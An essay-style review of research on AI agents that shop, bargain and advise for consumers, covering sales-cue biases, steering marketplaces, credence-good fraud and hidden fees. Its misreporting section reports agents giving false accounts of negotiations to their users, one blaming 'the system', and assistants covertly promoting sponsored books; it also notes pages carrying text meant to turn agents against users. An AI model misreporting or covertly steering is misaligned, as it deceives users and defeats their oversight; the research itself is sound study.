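Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are strongly biased choosers, but some of these responses may be what users want. Most people would be glad to have an agent that reliably bought the cheaper of two equally good products. When the products differed, the added line moved GPT-5 only slightly more than it moved people. It had a large effect only when ratings and prices were equal, so it may have served as a tie-breaker, which would do the user little harm. GPT-4.1 Nano's behavior is harder to defend, because it chose whichever product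 it saw first almost regardless of anything else.

Users can state their preferences, but the agents tended to overreact to them. When the instructions included "The user is on a tight budget", the agents chose almost entirely on price. A user who cares somewhat about price may therefore get the cheapest product even when a slightly more expensive one would have suited her much better.

#### Putting a price on a sales line

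Two sales lines can win a model's recommendation about equally often and still differ widely in how much they could cost the user. To measure this cost in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) added a line to one of two matched products and raised that product's price until the model recommended it only half the time. They tested seven models, with the full set of lines on GPT-4o. At equal prices, six of the lines each won at least 95 per cent of the time, but the price increases needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent, or from $2.40 to $32 on a $150 pair of headphones.

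Some of this premium may be reasonable, since a product that 10,000 customers have chosen may well be better. But one of the largest premiums came from describing a product with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and its rival with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The two statements mean the same thing, so a user who pays more for the first product gets nothing for the extra money.

Marketplace operators have other ways to influence an agent's choice. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports experiments in a mock shop that randomly varied products' positions, badges, prices and ratings. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10 per cent to 20 per cent with GPT-4.1, 24 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label reduced the chance from 10 per cent to about 8 or 9 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product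 from the second row to the first had about as much effect as halving its price. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect, and position still affected their choices when they read a plain text list instead of a web page.

### Marketplaces that steer

These experiments show what influences an agent's choices, but without a real user it is often unclear which product the agent should have bought. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by writing requests with exactly one best answer, such as the cheapest laptop that meets certain requirements. They built nine simulated marketplaces, each with a plain version that had no sales tactics and a steered version that had eight. Both versions had the same products and prices. The tactics included sponsored placement, rankings that buried some products, fees that appeared late and messages about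 scarcity, and they always favoured products other than the best one.

Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6 per cent of attempts in the plain version and 17.3 per cent in the steered version. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers had set to reason only briefly, fell from 91.0 to 53.8 per cent.

Li and colleagues traced the failures to three habits:

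- **Stopping too soon.** Moving an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results raised its purchases from 0 to 48 in 60 attempts. Agents had already opened its page in 45 of the 60 attempts before the move, so the slot changed how they judged the product as well as whether they saw it.
- **Inventing priorities.** Some requests asked for two qualities, such as low weight and long battery life, without ranking them. GPT-5.6 Sol usually bought whichever of the products it had inspected was best on the quality mentioned first. When the researchers reversed the order of the words, it usually bought the one that was best on the other quality.
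- **Deciding before the facts were in.** When search results showed only the price of a basic version, a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, made the wrong purchase in 35 of 60 attempts. The price of the version that the user needed was on the product page.

Newer models do much better. On 20 general shopping tasks with all the tactics switched on, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the best product when set to reason briefly. GPT-5.5 bought it in 11.7 per cent of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51.7 per cent. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90 per cent. The results from 2025 therefore probably overstate how easily a shop can steer the latest agents in a small catalogue.

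Large catalogues remained a problem. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, it bought the best one in 90 per cent of attempts in the plain version. In the steered version it failed all 50 times, even with more reasoning, and never went beyond the first few pages. Requiring the agent to establish the user's objective before browsing and check its decision before buying raised its success rate to 80 per cent.

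The benchmark counts every purchase except the best one as a failure, so it does not measure how much money users would lose. In the large catalogue, GPT-5.6 Sol still bought products that met the user's basic requirements. The benchmark also does not compare agents with people, who are also unlikely to read 88 pages of results.

*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compares 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more extensively than people did. A low position made agents less likely to inspect a listing, but the effect was smaller than for people. Agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle, which is not true of human shoppers. Position affected which listing agents chose mainly when they were set to reason briefly.

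Delegation may therefore help people who would only have looked at the first few results, but the benefit depends partly on how much the agent reasons, a setting they may not know about. More reasoning uses more computing power, so providers may be tempted to limit it.

Marketplaces can promote their preferred products, as shops always have. Some web pages also contain text designed to make an agent act against its user's instructions. This is a security problem, and an agent that resists ordinary sales tactics may still be vulnerable to it.

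### Agents that bargain

Sellers may have agents too, and the two agents can negotiate. Suppose a pair of headphones costs a seller $120 to supply and is worth $200 to the buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off, and bargaining decides how they divide the $80 difference. A seller who knows the buyer would pay $200 can hold out for $195.

A buying agent can easily reveal the most its user would pay. Alavi and Nozari found that when the agent had only a description of its user, such as a consultant who often takes long flights, the estimate of her maximum price rose by almost a dollar for each extra dollar she would have paid. When the agent instead had a budget in dollars and instructions to keep it secret, the estimate rose by only 21 cents.

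For agents that worked from a description, removing every mention of the user's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations hardly helped. The estimate still rose by 93 cents, because a seller could infer enough from the agent's questions about the products. The description that helps an agent find the right product therefore also weakens its position when it bargains. Alavi and Nozari measured what a seller could infer, so the effect on prices would depend on how well sellers used the information.

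Agents can also bargain badly. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents negotiate consumer purchases with each other. Alavi and Nozari report that some agents did much better than others, and that the negotiations could end in overspending and unreasonable deals. In the headphones example, a poor negotiator might pay $190 where a good one would pay $140. If it paid more than $200, the user would have been better off not buying the headphones.

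The user's instructions also affect how agents negotiate. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) ran an experiment in which people told agents how to negotiate for them. Erlei and Meub (2026) report in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* that people's personalities affected the agents' behaviour through these instructions. The agents often split the gains evenly, as people do, but outcomes varied more. Buecheler and colleagues cite another simulation in which selling agents got higher prices when instructed to anchor, which means opening with a figure that pulls the negotiation towards it.

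Most of these experiments involve one buyer and one seller. Bansal and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft released Magentic Marketplace, an open-source environment for studying how agents search and trade across a whole market.

### Sellers who know what the buyer needs

Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer, unlike someone buying headphones, relies on the seller to tell her what she needs. A driver whose car rattles, for example, doesn't know whether it needs a minor or a major repair, and the mechanic who tells her also sells the repair. Medical, legal and financial services often work the same way. The seller can do too little, do too much, or charge for work he has not done.

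Erlei and Meub simulated a market of this kind in which GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, played four buyers and four sellers. Each buyer is equally likely to have a minor or a major problem, and only the sellers can tell which. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the buyer. A minor repair costs the seller 2 but solves only minor problems, while a major repair costs 6 and solves both kinds. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

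If buyers can see which repair they receive, they can protect themselves by working out what the seller earns on each.

| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a minor repair | 3 | 3 |
| Price of a major repair | 7 | 6 |
| Seller's profit on a minor repair | 1 | 1 |
| Seller's profit on a major repair | 1 | 0 |
| Repair the seller has a reason to choose | The right one | Always minor |
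| Buyer's average gain | 5 | 2 |

Seller 2 looks cheaper but has a reason to sell everyone a minor repair, which leaves half of the buyers with an unsolved problem. Seller 1 earns the same whichever repair he sells, so he has no reason to cheat. In theory, buyers should prefer Seller 1.

The GPT-5.1 buyers based their decisions mainly on how low the prices were. In one set of single-round markets, sellers charged about 4 for a minor repair and 7 for a major one, which made minor repairs more profitable. Every buyer accepted. If sellers follow their incentives, this deal is worth only 1 on average to a buyer, so the buyers would have done better to stay out.

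In 16-round markets, competition lowered prices and most buyers took part, but the sellers kept cheating. Erlei and Meub compared these markets with a 2011 laboratory experiment in which people played almost the same game. The table covers markets where buyers could not recognise sellers from earlier rounds. "Selfish" sellers had instructions to maximise their own payoff, and "default" sellers had no stated goal.

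| Who traded | Could buyers see which repair they got? | Average price | Major problems given a minor repair | Buyer's gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | 5.35 | 73% | 1.21 |
| GPT-5.1, default | No | 4.66 | 100% | 1.61 |
| GPT-5.1, selfish | No | 3.95 | 100% | 2.50 |
| People | Yes | 5.19 | 53% | 2.18 |
| GPT-5.1, default | Yes | 2.70 | 100% | 1.33 |
| GPT-5.1, selfish | Yes | 2.67 | 97% | 1.93 |

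When buyers could not see the repair, the agents suffered more fraud than people but were still better off, because they paid less. The amount of fraud alone is therefore a poor measure of buyers' welfare. When buyers could see the repair, people gained much more than before, while the agents gained less. The extra information was of little use to buyers that did not consider what it implied about the seller's incentives.

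Being able to recognise sellers who had cheated them did not reliably help buyers either. In markets where buyers could not see the repair, it raised the four buyers' combined earnings over 16 rounds from $103 to $184 with default sellers, but reduced them from $160 to $55 with selfish ones. The buyers would have made $102 by staying out of the market.

The sellers' dishonesty may partly reflect the set-up. The instructions called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B" and told each model to find a strategy for the game, so GPT-5.1 might behave differently if it were told it was advising a real driver. Erlei and Meub did not test other models, and a newer one might work out the sellers' incentives. Sellers told to maximise the combined payoff of both sides rarely cheated, but a buyer has no say in what a seller tells his agent to do.

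## Whether users notice that an agent serves them badly

A driver whose agent pays for the wrong repair will find out when the car rattles again. A saver whose agent costs her 1 per cent a year gets no such signal, because the market moves her balance by far more than that. She can compare her results with a benchmark, but this takes longer than most people would guess.

### How long a shortfall takes to show

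Suppose the saver compares her portfolio each year with an index fund of similar risk. Let δ be the average amount by which the agent falls short each year, and let σ be the tracking volatility, which measures how much the gap between the two varies from year to year. Over T years, luck typically moves the average gap by σ/√T, its standard error. By the usual rule of thumb, she can treat luck as an unlikely explanation once the shortfall reaches two standard errors. This takes

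T = (2σ/δ)² years

| Yearly shortfall | Tracking volatility of 2% | Tracking volatility of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 64 years | 400 years |
| 1% | 16 years | 100 years |
| 2% | 4 years | 25 years |

Even these times are optimistic, because luck can make the measured shortfall smaller than the true one. After 100 years, a saver with a 1 per cent shortfall and 5 per cent volatility has only about an even chance of passing the test, and she would need about 200 years for an 80 per cent chance. Checking every month doesn't help, because each monthly figure is noisier relative to the shortfall, so she needs twelve times as many of them.

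Meanwhile the loss compounds. If $100,000 grows at 4 per cent a year instead of 5, it will be worth about $324,000 after 30 years instead of $432,000.

Clients learn little more about how well an agent serves them by comparing results with other clients, because the same market luck affects them all. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023) sorted clients of Vanguard's robo-adviser by how their holdings in shares changed over time, and 82 per cent fell into a single group.

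Purchases are easier to test. Suppose one shopping agent pays $5 more per item than another on average, and the gap varies by $20 from item to item. By the same formula, the test needs 64 items. A household might take years to buy that many, but a consumer organisation could price them all through both agents in a day.

A client does not need such a test for a stated fee, because she pays it whatever the market does. If a robo-adviser charges 0.30 per cent a year and its tracking volatility is 2 per cent, she would need 178 years of returns to detect the fee, but she can read it in the contract on the first day. She therefore learns more from comparing the fees of two similar services than from comparing their recent returns. Costs that are not in the contract, such as a commission that leads the agent to pick a worse fund, remain as hard to detect as any other shortfall.

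### Project Deal

In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude agents trade their belongings with one another. *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic's report on these trades, is unusually informative about whether users notice a bad agent, because the researchers knew who had the weaker agents and the users did not.

Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each agent then traded on the office's messaging system with a $100 budget, without consulting its user. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, in the market whose deals the employees later carried out.

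Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The table shows the difference Opus made. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equal.

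| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling an item | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

These differences were large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

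Before revealing which market was real, Anthropic showed the participants their results from all four and asked for their opinions. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, Opus's deals scored 4.05 for fairness and Haiku's scored 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results.

People may be able to tell the difference despite the 17 to 11 split, because the sample was small. With 28 people, Opus needed to win 20 comparisons for the result to reach the usual level of statistical significance. If 61 per cent of all users preferred the stronger model's results, as in this sample, a survey of this size would detect the preference only about one time in six. Some of the 11 may also have been right by their own preferences, since they were judging the items they got as well as the prices.

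Still, these people could compare both agents' results, but an ordinary user sees only one price for her bike. For 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. The reported p-value implies that this gap varied by about $9 from item to item, so a user would need to sell about 25 items through both agents to detect it. In the real market, the average participant sold fewer than three. Other mistakes were obvious immediately, such as when an agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned.

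Even if users had known they had a weaker model, they would have had no obvious way to make up for it. Telling an agent to bargain hard did not significantly change what buyers paid. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews.

Anthropic tested its own models on volunteers from its own staff, who were probably more comfortable with AI than most people. The sums were small, the trading partners were colleagues, and only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey. Everyone had Opus in the real market, so no deal that Haiku made was carried out. Anthropic notes that the price gaps may overstate Opus's advantage if the Opus agents found better opportunities to trade.

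### Steering and misreporting

An agent that steers its user towards certain products may leave clues in the conversation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people notice them. In the study, 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or an assistant that ran on one of five language models. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. On the search page, which listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of readers chose one, compared with 61.2 per cent of those using an assistant instructed to promote them.

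Only 22.3 per cent of the readers in this second group said they had noticed any bias. Those who noticed it usually named the right books, so the main difficulty was realising that anything was wrong. When the assistant also had instructions to hide its intentions, 40.7 per cent of readers still chose a sponsored book, and 14.6 per cent noticed a bias.

Readers' satisfaction did not reveal the steering either. Those who used the assistant were happier than those who used search, and about as likely to keep their book when offered $1 instead. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the rest, and many readers may have lost nothing. A company that promoted its most profitable products could do more harm.

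Even users who notice steering may not resist it. In an earlier experiment, Werner, Soraperra and Calvano (2024) had people choose between two products and got the same results among those who noticed the steering (*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*).

A user could ask the agent what it did, but the answer may be wrong. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations between agents. In some, another language model played the user and exchanged private messages with its agent. The agents misreported events to these users, or left out an important alternative, in about 13 per cent of negotiations. One agent promised its user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

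The rate of misreporting ranged from 1.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. It had almost no correlation with how much the user earned, so a good result is not a sign of an honest report. Agents with an active user earned 13.7 per cent more on average than agents with only written instructions. The users were simulated, and real users might catch more or fewer of the false reports.

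### What users go by instead

People are most tempted to judge an agent by its past results. In the experiment by Freer and colleagues, people chose which of five candidates to delegate to. Three had made high-quality decisions and earned between £2.50 and £3.50, while the other two had made low-quality decisions but were lucky and earned £4.60 and £8.50. When people saw just the earnings, only the two lucky candidates attracted many delegations. When they saw just the quality ratings, the three good candidates received nearly all the delegations. When they saw both, they most often chose a lucky candidate with a low rating.

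Seeing past earnings also seemed to distract people from the fee. When earnings were hidden, raising the fee from 10 pence to £1 reduced delegation by 14 percentage points. When people saw both earnings and quality ratings, the higher fee made almost no difference. A £1 fee may have looked small next to earnings of up to £8.50, even though the potential benefit of delegating was typically about 10 pence. Users can therefore know an agent's exact fee and still give it too little weight.

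Many participants in this experiment seemed to delegate mainly to avoid a decision or the blame for it. People with that motive have no particular reason to look for a skilled agent. Saving effort also mattered, since participants delegated a complicated portfolio choice 11 percentage points more often than a coin toss.

Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2020), in *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, offered 550 Swedish adults the chance to replace their own investment choices with an agent's. Of those offered an algorithm, 37.9 per cent delegated, compared with 25.9 per cent of those offered a finance professional who would earn the same as the client and 16.9 per cent of those offered a professional on a flat fee. Participants seem to have considered the professionals' incentives, which they could judge without data on results.

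They had no data on the algorithm's results either, only a short description of what it was programmed to do. Their decisions depended largely on trust. People whose trust in algorithms was one standard deviation higher were about 17 percentage points more likely to delegate to one. A one-standard-deviation increase in people's tendency to blame others raised delegation by 4.5 points across all three kinds of agent.

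Weaker decision-makers, who have the most to gain from a good agent, were more likely to delegate to the algorithm. But Freer and colleagues found no link between people's decision quality and their willingness to delegate to another person.

### Leaving too soon and trusting too much

Users also react to mistakes they can see. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people preferred human forecasters to more accurate algorithms, even after seeing how both performed. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Letting people adjust the algorithm can reduce it.

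Users who drop an agent after its first mistake may leave themselves worse off. Suppose a good shopping agent makes a visible mistake in 10 per cent of purchases, a poor one in 20 per cent, and the user herself in 30 per cent. If she drops any agent after its first mistake, there is a 65 per cent chance that she will drop the good agent within ten purchases and an 89 per cent chance that she will drop the poor one. She then goes back to shopping for herself and makes more mistakes than either agent would. One mistake in ten purchases should make her more confident that she has the good agent.

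An agent can produce a bad outcome without making a mistake. Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer let people delegate lottery choices to one of two kinds of algorithm. Most people were happy to use one that maximised the expected payoff, and they kept using it after a payoff of zero. Fewer people used one that tried to imitate their own preferences, and they were more likely to stop using it after a payoff of zero. Dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices was not the main reason for this difference. People may find bad luck easier to accept when they understand the agent's rule.

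Algorithm aversion is not universal. Participants in Holzmeister and colleagues' study preferred the algorithm to the professionals, perhaps because they had not seen it fail before they chose. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people who evaluated answers to economic questions did not systematically favour those written by humans.

The opposite error is overreliance, or following an agent when one's own judgment or another source would serve better. Both errors can occur in the same setting. In the British debt-advice experiment, some people turned down free and correct advice, yet participants were on average willing to pay more for the advice than it saved them.

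*AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports research in which consumers rejected about six in ten products that AI assistants recommended. *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026) reports that most consumers check recommendations before buying, especially for expensive or health-related products. Checking protects them from a wrong size or a brand they dislike. It helps less when an assistant never mentions the best product, and not at all when an agent completes the purchase before they can look.

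### Human advisers who keep clients from quitting

Vanguard's robo-adviser provides evidence of how people judge an agent whose quality stays the same. Vanguard assigned its dedicated human advisers by availability, so similar clients got different advisers more or less at random. Greig and colleagues split the advisers into two groups by how many of their other clients had stayed with the service.

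| | Clients of high-retention advisers | Clients of low-retention advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Still enrolled after one year | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| Still enrolled after three years | 90.6% | 86.8% |
| Quit per month after the market rose | 0.28% | 0.37% |
| Quit per month after the market fell | 0.30% | 0.51% |

The choice of adviser had no significant effect on clients' portfolios or returns, but clients of the low-retention advisers were much more likely to quit after the market fell. A market fall is poor evidence against the service, because a suitable benchmark would have fallen too.

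In a later version of the study, *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025) fitted a model in which clients learn about the service from its returns. Clients of high-retention advisers behaved as if they already had about 20 years of performance data when they joined, and other clients as if they had about 12. After three years of actual returns, the first group would give their own experience a weight of 3/(20 + 3), or 13 per cent, and the second group would give it 3/(12 + 3), or 20 per cent.

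It is sensible to give little weight to three years of returns, because a shortfall takes a long time to show. But the clients' initial confidence came from a conversation rather than from 20 years of data, and the same reassurance could keep people in a poor service. Greig and colleagues acknowledge that the advisers may have informed their clients or simply persuaded them.

Timing seems to have mattered. Advisers who kept more of their clients met with them more often in normal times, while the others became more active only after poor returns, when it was too late to stop clients from leaving.

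The researchers estimate that a client would need a one-off payment worth 9.6 per cent of her initial wealth to be as happy with a low-retention adviser as with a high-retention one. Most of this value comes from clients finding the service more reassuring or pleasant to use, which is a real benefit if it lasts. But the estimate relies on clients' decisions to stay, so it would also count it as a gain when an adviser persuades clients to stay with a service they ought to leave. Greig works at Vanguard, which earns more when clients stay.

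### Whether competition rewards good agents

Users who cannot be sure which agent is better may still choose the better one more often than not. Suppose two robo-advisers take the same risk, but one earns 1 percentage point a year more on average, and the difference between their annual returns has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. After three years, the better adviser has about a 64 per cent chance of being ahead. If customers choose by three-year returns, the better adviser's provider gets some reward for quality, but a worse rival can often win customers through luck.

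Clients who chase returns can also reward the wrong provider. In the earlier example of a wrong risk score, the right portfolio for the client had 49 per cent in shares, and one with 98 per cent in shares was worth no more to her than treasury bills. If returns follow a normal distribution, the riskier portfolio will have the higher three-year return about 71 per cent of the time. In these examples, clients who compare returns reward excessive risk more reliably than skill.

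Hidden steering creates a similar problem. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, readers kept their books about as often whether or not the assistant had promoted some of them. A company that sells promotion could therefore use the revenue to charge less than an honest rival, and few of its users would leave out of dissatisfaction.

Competition should work better when users can judge quality quickly or have a reliable measure of it. A traveller can check an agent's hotel price on another website in a minute. In Freer and colleagues' experiment, the good candidates won nearly all the business once people saw quality ratings instead of earnings. Published benchmarks might similarly help users choose good automated agents.

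Expert users may also protect everyone else, because a provider that wants to keep the experts has to offer a good service. This protection depends on the provider treating all users alike. An agent that adapts to each user could serve experts well and others badly, and the experts' good reviews would then attract people whom the agent serves badly.

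## How sellers respond and what happens to people without agents

Careful shoppers can protect careless ones when a seller has to charge everybody the same price. If enough customers compare prices, a seller that raises its price loses too much business. Agents could protect buyers who have none in the same way. But if a seller earns much of its income from fees that customers can avoid, careful shoppers may save money at the expense of careless ones. Armstrong and Vickers contrast these two possibilities in *Consumer Protection and Contingent Charges* (2012), which covers charges such as overdraft fees that only some bank customers pay.

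### How hidden fees lower the advertised price

Suppose it costs a company $80 to rent out a car for a day. The company adds a $10 extra to each bill, which costs it nothing to provide and which customers can cancel online. If nobody cancels, competition pushes the daily rate down to $70, where the company just covers its costs. If half the customers then get agents that cancel the extra, the company collects an average of only $5 per customer from it and has to raise the daily rate to $75.

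| Customers with agents | Daily rate | Total with an agent | Total without an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70 | – | $80 |
| 10% | $71 | $71 | $81 |
| 50% | $75 | $75 | $85 |
| 90% | $79 | $79 | $89 |
| All | $80 | $80 | – |

Customers pay $80 on average in every row, so the agents only move money from customers without them to customers with them. The first few people to get an agent save almost $10 a day, but once everyone has one, they all pay what they paid at the start. Nobody would then want to give up her agent, because she would pay $90 without it. Researchers who compared people with and without agents in the same market would find a $10 difference however many people had them, and could easily mistake it for an overall gain.

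An honest rival could offer the car for $80 with no extras, which would save unassisted customers $5 when half of the others have agents. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why this may fail. A customer who learns about the extra from the rival's advertisement also learns that she can rent from the first company for $75 and cancel the extra, so the rival informs her without winning her business. The paper calls this the "curse of debiasing" and concludes that hidden fees can survive in highly competitive markets even when advertising is free.

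The example assumes that the company keeps the fee and cannot tell who has an agent. If it could charge agents' users a separate rate of $80, both groups would pay $80 and the subsidy would disappear. The example also leaves out the time careful customers already spend cancelling extras. An agent that saves them this time makes them better off without making anyone else worse off.

### A simulated rental market

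Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a market of this kind. Language models played 200 renters, their assistants and six competing sellers. A day's car rental cost the seller $80, and the advertised rate was about $70. Sellers made up the difference with two fees. A renter could cancel an add-on of up to $12 online before a deadline, but she could avoid a refuelling charge of up to $15 only by filling the tank herself. If she failed to book a car, she had to spend $120 on taxis.

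Half of the renters then received an assistant that could cancel the add-on after they approved its plan. A tenth of the renters never had one, and Huang and Xiao used this group to measure the effect on unassisted consumers. They ran each market with and without assistants, using the same renters and the same random events. They also either froze the sellers' terms or let the sellers adapt. Sellers could change the rate and the fees, display the fees more or less prominently, or make cancelling harder. They could not see who had an assistant.

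The assistants saved their users $13.7 per renter-day when sellers did not adapt, and $8.7 after they did. The table compares the results from 30 markets with a forecast from a simpler simulation that replaced the models with fixed rules based on their measured behaviour.

| After sellers adapt | Forecast | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per renter-day with an assistant | $5.6 | $8.7 |
| Rise in the daily rate | $9.6 | $4.4 |
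| Extra cost per renter-day without an assistant | $3.6 | $0.4 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for unassisted renters runs from a saving of $0.6 to an extra cost of $1.3, on spending of about $100 a day. The simulation therefore contradicts the forecast, though these renters may still pay slightly more. The first ten markets showed an extra cost of $1.7, just distinguishable from zero, while the next 20 showed a saving of $0.3.

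Unassisted renters avoided most of the burden because the sellers raised the daily rate but lowered both fees, whereas the company in the earlier example kept its fees. About a fifth of the time, a seller charged no fees at all. The share of rentals in which unassisted renters paid the add-on was 30 percentage points lower, which helped offset the higher rate.

Of the remaining $8.7 saving, $5.0 came from lower bills and $3.7 from getting a car at all. Without assistants, these renters ended nearly 15 per cent of days without a car, often because they used up their free hours before they finished a booking. With assistants, this almost never happened. Huang and Xiao warn that people may fail less often than this, so $5.0 is probably a better guide to what they would save.

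#### Renters who read the contract but fail to act

The simulated renters read some fine print on 82.5 per cent of days, whereas field data suggest that at most 1 per cent of real shoppers open it. Yet without help, the simulated renters cancelled the add-on in time in only 36 per cent of rentals. This rose to 97 per cent with an assistant that could act for them and 93 per cent with one that could only give advice. Real people might follow advice less reliably, as they did in the British debt experiment.

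Huang and Xiao had planned to treat this much reading as disqualifying. They went ahead under a fallback rule that limits their conclusions to people who read but fail to act. Such people can look for sellers with low fees, which gives sellers a reason to disclose their fees. On average, 5.6 of the six sellers held a badge for listing both charges and not obstructing cancellation, though the sellers were not responding to the assistants. The curse of debiasing is also weaker here, because a renter who knows about a fee but expects to miss the deadline has a good reason to choose an honest rival.

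Sellers whose customers never read the terms can earn more from hidden fees, so assistants may disrupt a larger subsidy. When Huang and Xiao replaced the renters with simple programs that did not read, the sellers obstructed cancellation in about half the shops, and unassisted renters paid $5.6 more a day. They ran too few of these markets to rule out that the true difference is zero, but it suggests that the reassuring result may not carry over to human customers.

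The results also depended on the sellers' software. When a different language model played the sellers, they charged no fees 87 per cent of the time. When that model family played every role, the arrival of assistants saved unassisted renters $4.7 a day. In the simulations in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), outcomes also varied widely with the software that set prices, and consumers received between 0 and 96 per cent of the available gains from trade.

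Sellers could protect their fees by letting renters cancel only by telephone, which reduced the success rate with an assistant to 13 per cent. Few sellers in the main simulation obstructed cancellation, but real companies already use tests that block automated visitors.

### Late fees and a shopping tool

Real shoppers spend more when a mandatory fee appears late in the purchase, a practice called drip pricing. Foy (2021), in *Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees*, describes a field experiment at StubHub, a ticket marketplace, where late fees raised spending by about 21 per cent. *Price Salience and Product Choice*, the academic paper on the experiment, reports that buyers who saw the fees from the start bought fewer tickets and chose cheaper ones. Sellers responded to late fees by listing better tickets, so they adapt what they offer as well as what they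 charge.

Lu, Markovits, Miller and Van Loo (2025) tested whether a shopping tool can protect buyers from drip pricing. They gave 1,608 people $15 each to buy gift cards in an online marketplace. Fees revealed late in the purchase raised the average price paid for identical cards by about 10 per cent, and by 13 per cent at most. Randomly chosen participants had an automated assistant that linked to a cheaper identical card. The assistant made overpayment 63 per cent less common, and the researchers calculated that a seller would then earn more by showing the full price upfront.

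The shopping example is more encouraging for consumers without agents than the rental example. The rental agent cancels the extra but still rents the car, so the company loses only the fee. The shopping tool sends the buyer to another seller, so a seller who hides a fee can lose the whole sale. If enough buyers have such a tool, sellers have a reason to show honest prices to everyone.

But the researchers set the prices, so the experiment does not show how sellers would respond or how many buyers would need the tool. Gift cards are also unusually easy to compare. A tool that had to judge whether two hotel rooms were equally good would make more mistakes, and sellers could make their rooms harder to compare.

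### When better agents weaken competition

Agents can also change prices in markets without hidden fees. *The Welfare Impact of Large Language Models* (Delaprez and Hortaçsu, 2026) compares people's restaurant purchases with the choices ChatGPT would have made for them, and uses a market model to estimate the effects on welfare. Delegation would reduce calories by up to 18 per cent. Consumers who delegated would gain substantially and firms' profits would rise, while other consumers would lose slightly.

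Sellers in the model charge every customer the same price, so demand from agents can raise the price for people who order for themselves. Delegation would also drive many varieties off the market, which would hurt anyone who liked them. The estimated gain to people who delegate is less certain than their change in diet, because it depends on what they truly want, and an agent's choices do not reveal this.

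Prices can also rise when an agent judges quality better than its user. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a platform that sells two of three products of different quality. Shoppers who compare products themselves give too much weight to either price or quality, whichever stands out. Suppose the platform sells the best product and the middling one. Shoppers tend to undervalue the difference in quality, which limits what the sellers can charge. An agent values the difference fully and also has access to the worst product. If that product is too poor to compete much, both of the platform's products can become more expensive.

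If the platform sells the best and worst products instead, an assistant that also recommends the middling one lowers the prices of both, but some shoppers still lose. A shopper who used to buy the best product now sees it beside one that is only slightly worse and noticeably cheaper. She switches, and may lose more in quality than she saves, even though the best product has become cheaper too. An agent that chose for her would avoid this mistake. The model assumes that the software knows each shopper's tastes exactly and that either everyone or nobody has access to it, so it does not cover shoppers who lack an assistant in a market where others have one.

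Whether agents help also depends on how they improve search. In *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) model rational consumers who search for sellers on a platform that passes on what earlier consumers found. They prove that consumers do better in the long run when agents let them check more sellers for the same effort. But consumers can do worse when agents tell them before a purchase what they would otherwise learn afterwards, if the platform records only that a seller didn't suit someone and not why. For example, customers may stop contacting a good caterer who was only busy on a few dates.

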